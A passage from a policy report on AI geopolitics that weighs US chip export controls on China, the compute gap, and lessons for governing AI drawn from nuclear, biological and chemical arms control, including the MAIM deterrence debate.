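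The order was new in law as well as in scale. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and companies had relied on that advice. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. The order was also a poorly targeted way to stay ahead of China. A chip licence can single out a Chinese buyer, but the order also cut off Canadian lawyers and American hospitals.

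Chip controls don't directly prevent distillation, which requires only a rival model's answers. In January 2025, more than a year before the order to Anthropic, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek was doing this. In BIS's traditional view, this breaks a company's terms of use but not export law. If a court accepted the reasoning behind the June order, selling a model's answers to a Chinese lab could require a licence.

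Outsiders cannot easily check the facts, because the American companies that hold the account records compete with the developers they accuse. A Chinese model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from Claude's answers on public web pages. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, whereas Beijing's defence that distillation is normal practice holds for developers who distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

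### A small gap in models and a large gap in compute

Estimates of how far China is behind differ widely because they measure different things.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best Chinese and American models | About 7 months on average |
| AI Security Institute (UK), July 2026 | Open-weight and leading models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
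| Späth | Time open models take to match leading ones in general | 3 to 6 months |
| Institute for Progress | Compute of the top American and Chinese labs | About 16 times |
| Rhodium Group | TSMC's advanced chip capacity and that of Huawei and SMIC | Over 11 times |

The first three rows cover only models that outsiders can test, which leaves out any that labs keep private. The open-weight estimates also include non-Chinese open models and exclude closed Chinese ones. Still, the gap is well under a year in all these estimates.

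A 16-fold difference in compute can produce such a small gap partly because each extra chip helps less than the one before, and partly because Chinese labs learn from American models.

Labs use compute for training, experiments and serving customers. A lab with few chips can put a larger share of them into one big training run and produce a model close to the frontier, but then it has fewer chips to run the model for users. Tests of a lab's best model do not measure that shortage. The shortage would matter much more if labs began to rely on millions of AI agents to do research, because a country with more chips could run more agents.

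National figures for compute also miss some of the chips that Chinese labs use. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If both estimates are roughly right, smuggled chips were a large addition to China's own production. Both estimates are now old, and Huawei's output has probably grown.

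More recently, researchers found numerical patterns in the parameters of leading Chinese open models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The United States has never allowed China to buy these chips. The patterns don't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia, and renting was not clearly illegal when the labs trained these models. But if the finding is right, China has had better access to American chips than the rules suggest.

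### Retaliation through minerals

China has copied some American methods in its own controls. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced new chip restrictions, China banned sales of minerals and superhard materials to the United States. It also began checking more strictly who would use its graphite. In October 2025 it claimed control over some foreign-made goods that contained even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does with goods made using American technology.

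China's curbs on mineral exports have worked better than most of its other responses to the chip controls. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says they helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China's leverage varies by mineral. The US government estimates that in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium but only 36% of its mined antimony, which other countries could replace more easily.

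After the November rule on rented chips, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of violating understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. A week later the ministry extended the pause on the minerals ban, but only until 27 January, so Beijing can let the pause lapse before the February deadline for data centres.

Mineral controls also encourage customers to find other suppliers. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan spent a decade and public money cutting its dependence on Chinese rare earths from around 90% to around 60%, which still left it buying most of them from China. China is in a similar position with chips, where it has remained exposed through years of trying to become self-reliant.

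### What CoCom achieved

Technology controls had a longer test under CoCom, the Cold War export committee, where any member could block an exception for a listed product. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of relying on its own designs, and in the 1980s its machines were still years behind American ones.

CoCom deserves some credit for that gap, but central planning caused much of it. Soviet factories had little reason to improve their products and few customers abroad. China's chipmakers compete with one another, already sell older chips to the world, and can spend what they earn on developing better ones. China's lag may therefore be much shorter than the Soviet one, which lasted for decades.

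CoCom also had trouble keeping its members to shared restrictions. During the Korean War the allies restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. British companies wanted to sell to China, and in 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions on its own. In the 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and the allies learned of it only years later.

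CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and decides by consensus, so it is little use against Russia or its partners. The United States instead deals directly with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines. Few countries make these machines, so this is easier than getting CoCom's 17 governments to agree. But the agreement could weaken if the Dutch or Japanese government decided it was losing too much in sales to China.

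### Which effect is larger?

Supporters of the controls argue that compute is China's scarcest input for AI and that the country cannot make up the shortage soon, so every chip it fails to get means a smaller training run or fewer users. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, lent this argument some support when he said the rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in making the rule sound harmful, but Chinese companies would be unlikely to rent so much computing abroad if they had enough at home.

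Opponents reply that the controls created a captive market for Huawei. Before 2022, Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips because they were better, so Huawei had few customers and little money to improve its own. Once Washington could cut off Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies had a reason to buy Chinese ones even if they were worse. If Huawei eventually makes good chips in large numbers, the United States will lose the Chinese market and its ability to restrict China, and Huawei will have more chips to sell to countries that want a second supplier.

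When Washington offered China better chips in the H200 episode, Beijing turned most of them away. Opponents of the controls can say that Beijing had already decided, because of the controls, never to depend on American chips again. Supporters can answer that loosening the controls did not win China back as a customer, so the United States gains little from selling. China's large chip programmes began before the controls, which suggests that Beijing would have sought self-reliance anyway, though perhaps with less support from companies that preferred Nvidia.

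The controls have so far probably denied China a good deal of compute and delayed its best models by a few months. Their effect on Chinese self-reliance is harder to measure, because nobody knows how fast Huawei would have grown without them. Which effect matters more depends on how long the rivalry lasts. If AI takes over AI research by 2028, the chips that China cannot get now matter most, but if the contest lasts several decades, a Chinese industry that no longer needs American suppliers is the bigger concern.

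Production and compute data would help to separate the two effects. If the controls drive self-reliance, Chinese production since 2022 should have grown faster in restricted products, such as AI chips, than in similar products that China can still buy freely. It would also help to know how much of China's new compute is domestic and whether China's total compute is growing faster or slower than America's. Huawei's chip count would be misleading on its own, because some of its chips contained TSMC silicon and one foreign chip may perform as well as several Chinese ones.

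The rule on rented chips will provide another test. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that Chinese labs would fall about three months further behind if the rule deprived them of half their compute. If the gap grows by that much in late 2027, that would suggest the rule worked. If the gap stays the same, Chinese labs probably found other chips or needed fewer than Washington thought.

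## What nuclear history teaches: international control, non-proliferation and deterrence

The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals and still agreed to limit their most dangerous weapons, so people who want limits on AI often look to nuclear history. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it. They deal with four subjects:

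- how scientists and governments handled nuclear technology in its first years
- how rivals managed the danger of war
- which international institutions and agreements worked
- how regulators keep nuclear power safe within one country

Hatz finds the works on domestic safety the most optimistic. Some propose requiring AI developers to show that certain risks stay below a set limit, as the nuclear industry must. A government can adopt such a rule without a rival's consent. The other three subjects involve rivals, and the record on them is mixed.

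Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can help despite the differences that often lead critics to dismiss it. The comparison gives people precise terms for thinking about deterrence and stability, shows them which approaches failed, and makes bold proposals more credible because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. Studying nuclear inspection could also show whether it works only because inspectors can weigh uranium, which would matter to anyone who wants to copy it for AI.

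This defence is sensible, but Hatz's selection of works favours it. She left out works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case in any depth, and many people who reject the comparison probably wrote works of that kind. There has also been only one nuclear age, so nobody can say how often the same choices would have led to the same outcome.

### Where AI resembles nuclear technology

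Nuclear technology and AI both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. Their differences matter more for controlling them.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | A bomb is only a weapon, though reactors produce electricity | One model can do office work and help fight a war |
| Developers | Governments, from the start | Mostly private companies |
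| Scarce ingredient | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, with few civilian uses | Advanced chips, with many civilian uses |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more of the scarce material | Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them |
| Visibility | Production plants and tests leave physical traces | Large data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
| Agreement on the danger | The whole world saw what happened to Hiroshima | Experts and governments disagree |

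The ease of copying AI models is probably the hardest difference from nuclear weapons to get around. A state that secretly builds one bomb still has to produce material for the next, while a state or criminal group that steals one model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Controls on chips can therefore stop someone from training a new model, but they are much less effective against a model that has already leaked.

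### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and its government offered to give them up. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal had drawn up the plan that spring. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential of the advisers. According to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), they decided that ordinary inspections would not be enough and proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards.

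The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that a plant making fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended, and a government could change its mind overnight. If the proposed international Authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose, and other countries would notice long before it produced a bomb. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would not get far ahead of the others. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation between Washington and Moscow and did not call for immediate punishment of violators.

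President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as quoted by Williams (2005). He had made the plan tougher by adding swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The controls would take effect in stages, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing bombs destroyed before any system of control was set up. The two sides argued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

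*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the main study of this failure, found that even radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government may endorse a plan that it expects its rival to reject. In this case, support faded as the Cold War began, and excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and concern for national sovereignty also hurt the effort.

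Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 report Hatz summarises, put more weight on fairness. They conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The order of the steps supported that suspicion. If the process had stopped halfway, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Even if every step had gone as promised, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build a bomb.

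Fairer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The American and Soviet governments both knew what the weapon could do, yet they failed to agree on controlling it in 1946. This gives reason to doubt that a frightening accident would bring Washington and Beijing together on AI, as some people hope.

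The Soviets suspected that the Baruch Plan of 1946 would lock in the American lead in nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement that would lock in one side's lead could fail for the same reason. China was similarly suspicious of Amodei's September 2026 proposals for pacing AI. A plan would have a better chance if each step required both sides to give something up. The United States could, for example, ease some chip controls as China allowed checks on its data centres. But it could not take the chips back if China then ended the checks, so the Americans would have the same kind of worry that the Soviets had in 1946.

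Zaidi and Dafoe think extreme proposals become politically possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics already seems to be in crisis. For nuclear weapons, that opportunity lasted only a few years, and American officials had only months in 1946 to write their proposal. Anyone who wants to use a similar moment for AI therefore needs a worked-out proposal before it arrives.

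Secrecy did not preserve the American lead for long either. Soviet spies passed on so much from the Manhattan Project that the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. In a 2022 study covered by Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord expects key ideas about AI to leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and rivals to stay close behind. That would leave little time for safety research at the end, so he concludes that AI developers should not put it off until just before they build very powerful systems. This counts against any plan to win the race first and make AI safe afterwards.

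### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

After international control failed, governments turned to the smaller goal of keeping the number of nuclear powers low. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It is a bargain between two unequal groups:

- States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear material.
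- The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, may keep their weapons. They promise not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.
- Every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology should help the rest.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks states' nuclear material through a system known as safeguards, which works much like an audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the state's records. They aim to detect in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

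An audit of declared material can miss a plant that a state never declared. Inspectors learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, and in 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives them wider access. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, but it can't force a state to comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

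Even so, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and more than sixty years later there are nine. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also deserve some of the credit, because they gave those countries less reason to build bombs.

Several AI leaders and researchers have called for an "IAEA for AI". Hatz finds that most studies of this idea stress how poorly the IAEA model fits AI. Software is much harder to track than uranium, AI changes faster than an international body can write rules, and companies do most of the work. A more basic problem is that copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't detect the copying by checking what is left, as they can when uranium is removed. Inspectors could count chips, but what they might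 learn from that is a separate question.

The treaty's political history is more useful for thinking about AI than its inspection system. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable situation would look like.

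By that logic, Washington and Beijing might agree to keep dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists before they agree to limit themselves. Open-weight models would be the main obstacle. China's offer to developing countries rests on sharing its models freely, and a serious non-proliferation agreement would require China to hold back the most capable ones. The agreement would also divide the world into states that may have the best AI and states that may not, an inequality that Xi Jinping tells developing countries to resist.

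### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts this bargain to AI. Its name comes from Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, in which members would make three commitments.

Members would first regulate frontier AI at home under common safety standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. They would also share the benefits of AI, above all with poorer members, through cash, computing capacity, cheap access to models or help with local adaptation. Finally, they would keep dangerous systems from non-members by protecting models from theft and restricting exports of chips and cloud computing.

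Each commitment is meant to support the others. The benefits compensate members for accepting regulation, and the export restrictions stop outsiders from undercutting members that regulate. An international body would write the standards, and each government would apply them through its own laws. That body's experts, other members and the intelligence services of powerful members would look for violations. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips.

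Pax Silica includes some of these members and also aims to coordinate restrictions, but it lacks the other half of the bargain, common safety standards and a right to share in the benefits.

O'Keefe acknowledges weaknesses in his plan. Chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them does much more harm. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Governments may be lenient with their national champions, and would find it harder to police AI that they develop themselves.

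Sharing benefits is also difficult. If members receive the models themselves, a member that cheats can leave the agreement and keep them. Running the models in American data centres would let the supplier cut off a cheating member, but many governments would be reluctant to accept that after the Fable 5 shutdown. The NPT had less of this problem, because a power reactor is useful for decades without giving its owner a bomb.

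O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be able to join. He thinks that if China builds its own advanced chips, leaving it out would seriously weaken the agreement. An agreement that excluded China would therefore be weakest after export controls had stopped working, which is when it would matter most. It could still help the United States and its allies agree on safety rules, but it would not settle anything with China.

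### How mutual vulnerability made limits possible

During the 1960s the Soviet Union built enough missiles to destroy the United States even after an American first strike. The United States could already do the same to the Soviet Union. This situation became known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). It depended on weapons that could survive an attack, especially missiles on submarines that an enemy could not find. Neither side could gain by striking first, and neither had to fire quickly in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons.

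MAD also made limits easier to accept. A country that can already destroy its rival several times over gains little from another hundred missiles and loses little by agreeing not to build them. But a missile shield on one side would push the other to build more missiles, so in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to two defended areas with 100 interceptors apiece. They agreed to leave their cities exposed because that kept both sides cautious.

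In 1972, an agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, so neither had to let inspectors in. But the agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries went on fitting several to each missile. An AI agreement that limited only the number of chips could go wrong in the same way if developers focused on getting more out of each chip.

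Cooperation on safety went less smoothly than this might suggest. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, examined American attempts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China secure their nuclear weapons. In Hatz's summary, he found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side may expose its secrets. A country could easily tell a rival that an AI safeguard exists, but helping the rival's engineers fit it to a frontier model would mean learning a good deal about that model.

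### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way for deterrence to work for AI before anyone has built a superintelligence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later restated the idea and answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

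The argument rests on states' fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. If one state alone builds superintelligence, its rivals lose whether or not it keeps control of the system, so they would rather disable the project than wait. Their options range from covert interference to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. A government that expects this response has little reason to try to build superintelligence alone.

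Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that states would behave this way whether or not anyone recommended it, and they want to make the behaviour more orderly. Rivals would discuss which projects they would not tolerate, start with mild measures and escalate only gradually, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that they seemed to be preparing a bid for dominance. Over time, inspections would replace spying. The rest of the strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and keep the United States competitive.

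Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, despite the similar name. MAD kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM works only if both sides can strike first. Hardening data centres would therefore undermine MAIM, even though hardening missile silos made the Cold War safer. Better security against theft, which Aschenbrenner and others want for American labs, would also make it harder for China to see what the labs were doing or to stop it.

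Hendrycks and Khoja accept that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence, but they think critics make too much of the difference. They say the better comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM has to last only some years, until governments can check each other's AI projects more reliably.

The comparison with Iran is less encouraging than its proponents suggest. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where its most highly enriched uranium was. An attack can thus remove the visibility that deterrence depends on. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

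### What MAIM would need in order to work

For MAIM to work, rivals must know which projects would provoke sabotage and be able to detect them in time. They must also believe that the sabotage would succeed and that it would not lead to war. Critics have disputed each of these conditions.

The trigger Hendrycks suggests is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM*, an essay the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as its author's own view, objects that research will be automated gradually, so a state could keep taking small steps, none of which seemed worth a conflict.

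Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested where the threshold is. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because everyone would know if the American power grid went down, whereas a lab could begin fully automated research without anyone outside noticing, and perhaps without its own managers agreeing on when it began.

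In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals' progress is much harder to observe than MAIM assumes. A satellite can find a big data centre but can't show whether it is running chatbots or training new models. To solve this, the proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to push rivals into accepting inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, since a government needs to see a project before it can credibly threaten to sabotage it.

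However, intelligence agencies will spy on AI labs in any case, many labs have poor security, and the largest projects need too much hardware and electricity to be hidden easily. Large projects may become easier to hide if developers learn to spread a training run over many small sites.

**The warning time** depends on how fast AI improves itself. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that AI could go from the first automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a government to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if progress is slow enough, rivals can keep up, so nobody gains a decisive advantage and there is no reason to attack. MAIM therefore fits only if progress is slow enough for governments to respond but fast enough to give one side a decisive advantage.

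The threat of sabotage has to be strong enough to outweigh the appeal of superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 1 to a state, a sabotaged project is a loss of 0.1, and stopping voluntarily is worth 0. If sabotage works 80% of the time, pursuing superintelligence has an expected value of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage would have to work more than 91% of the time to deter it. Alternatively, the attacker could make failure worse. At an 80% success rate, a loss of more than 0.25 would be enough, but the attacker can inflict that only by damaging things other than the AI project.

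The numbers are invented, but the MIRI essay describes roughly this dilemma. Sabotage probably delays a project without ending it, because developers can resume from an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In two sets of war games that the essay's author knew of, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI programmes, and both programmes continued more slowly. Threatening wider damage would deter more but be much more dangerous.

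Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if a determined state continues. That state must spend money it could have used for research on protection instead, and its refusal to stop reveals its intentions. They doubt that any state would continue against such resistance.

The critics are most convincing when they doubt that the conflict could be kept under control. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined MAIM soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr recalls that they concluded neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also expected both sides to watch each other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if developers learn to resist hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. *AI Governance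 to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that most known sabotage has taken place in wartime, so leaders might not dare to order it in peacetime.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are dangers of any race to superintelligence. They argue that a government that feared for its survival might attack with or without a doctrine, and that agreed steps would at least give both sides a chance to back down. This is a fair defence of discussing thresholds in advance, but a weaker one of making threats, because a public threat is hard to withdraw if the intelligence behind it turns out to be wrong.

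Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the potential saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then act and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down in response. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that all three happen, and a 17% chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China acts and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but he finds MAIM fairly plausible, and few governments would want to rely on a 25% chance.

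### Resilience as another form of deterrence

Some of MAIM's critics draw on a part of Cold War history that it leaves out, the ability to survive an attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its cyber defences, closely monitor the other's progress and avoid falling far behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster, whichever country reaches AGI first. They would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons.

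Resilience is less provocative than threatening sabotage, and much of it would be worthwhile anyway. It rests on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side total power. If progress instead accelerates suddenly, dispersed and hidden data centres would make a secret bid for dominance easier. Resilience also offers limited protection against an AI that escapes its developers' control.

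Which approach makes sense depends partly on whether leaders fear a sudden shift in power. Mazarr reports that neither government has behaved as if it feared one, and that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual. *Qiushi*'s warning in November 2026 about an intelligence explosion may be an early sign of change. If Beijing believed that such an explosion was close and would happen in America, it might consider sabotage whether or not it knew of MAIM.

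### Which lessons carry over to AI

The political lesson of the Baruch Plan is that a government that is behind will reject an agreement that keeps it there. This lesson carries over to AI best because it depends on how rivals see each other and hardly at all on the technology. Any offer to China therefore has to address the American lead in chips from the start.

Part of the idea behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report also applies to AI. The report proposed forbidding an early step that outsiders could see, so that nobody would have to judge a rival's intentions at the last minute. The MIRI essay suggests something similar for AI: limits on making advanced chips, or on how many of them a state may gather in one place. Such limits would be easier to monitor than limits on what a model can do. But they would also hold back a great deal of harmless AI, whereas the ban on national uranium plants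 would have affected an industry that barely existed in 1946.

The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material does not work for AI models, and MAD's stability does not extend to a situation in which both sides are vulnerable to a first strike. SALT was possible because by 1972 another missile added almost nothing to either side's security, whereas another large data centre still brings better products, faster research and perhaps military power. Washington and Beijing are therefore unlikely to decide that they have enough AI and limit it for that reason. They would need some other motive, such as a shared fear of losing control of it, and nuclear history offers little guidance on that fear because warheads have no goals of their own.

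## What biological and chemical disarmament teaches

In some ways, biological and chemical weapons resemble AI more than nuclear weapons do, because they draw on ordinary science and industry. A fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. Private companies and universities have much of the expertise, and a weapons laboratory can be small enough to pass for a drug company's. A stolen sample of bacteria can be grown into a stockpile, much as one copy of a model can become thousands.

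A stolen germ sample is less useful to a thief than a stolen AI model, because the thief still needs skill to grow, store and spread the germs. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax failed. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

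Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It left them free to make and store these weapons, and many reserved the right to use them in retaliation, so in practice it was a promise not to use them first. Italy broke that promise in Ethiopia in the 1930s. Germany and the Allies had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use them on each other's armies, partly because each side expected the other to retaliate with gas.

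The United States went much further on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons and limited American work to defences such as vaccines. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. He said in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969) that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He did not give up chemical weapons, but promised that the United States would never use them first.

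Treating biological and chemical weapons separately made an agreement easier. Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in August 1969, and only Canada had backed it before Nixon added American support later that year. The U.S. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, issued the same day as Nixon's announcement, told officials to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". Governments signed the biological treaty within three years but did not sign the chemical one until 1993.

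Nixon's motives for renouncing biological weapons are still unclear. A six-month review had found that they gave the United States no compelling military advantage. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. But secret American trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. The book review suggests that Nixon wanted other countries to think germ weapons were not worth having, because a poor country might otherwise build them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". If so, he was also protecting an American advantage. Frontier AI favours the countries that already have the most chips, so they would lose an advantage by giving it up.

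The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and it has 189 members, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office. The treaty bans biological agents by purpose instead of by name. Members may not make or keep them in types or amounts that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A laboratory can therefore keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but would struggle to justify keeping a tonne for that purpose.

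A ban based on purpose covers germs that nobody has created yet, but it also leaves room for argument about what counts as a weapon. Switzerland reserved the right to decide which equipment the treaty covered, and the United States objected. It held that the ban covered equipment whose design showed that it was meant for weapons. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, points out that few items would meet that test.

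Governments could write a similar ban for AI, for example on training models to design biological weapons. But it would not prevent loss of control, because a company with peaceful aims could still build a system that escapes its control.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

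The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it. From 1973 to 1991 it ran Biopreparat, a network of research and production sites disguised as civilian biotechnology. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox, some of it for intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

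Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, another leading figure, left for the United States in 1992 and later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Because the treaty had no inspections, it did not expose Soviet cheating or assure the Soviets that the United States had really stopped.

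A secret AI project might be even less likely than Biopreparat to produce a defector, because it would need far fewer specialists. But its data centres would be harder to hide than fermenters.

### Why the inspection plan collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so in 1987 its members began sending each other yearly reports on their laboratories, defence programmes and disease outbreaks. The Soviet Union took part while Biopreparat was running, so the reports did little to expose cheating.

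After the Cold War, negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). A draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which ran the talks, had sections on lists of germs and toxins, equipment, thresholds, declarations and consultations. Square brackets around many of the headings marked what governments had not yet agreed on. In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, and the talks collapsed.

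Washington thought the protocol was both too weak and too intrusive. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities" (quoted by Wasil and colleagues). American officials also feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. These complaints are compatible because equipment that can grow germs is so common that reliable inspection would require visits to a large part of the industry, and each extra visit would put more trade secrets at risk.

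AI companies could make the same complaint with more force. An inspector who left with a model's parameters would have the product itself, whereas one who saw a drug factory would still need years and a factory to copy its products.

In 2024 the biological treaty's support unit had three full-time staff.

### Inspectors for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. It also defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, but it set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to check compliance. The OPCW has 193 member states.

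Each state first declares its weapons, its weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals. The rules depend on how useful a chemical is outside war. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so a state may make only tiny amounts for purposes such as medical research. Industry needs phosgene in bulk, so companies may make as much as they like but must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year. Inspectors then visit declared sites to check the declarations.

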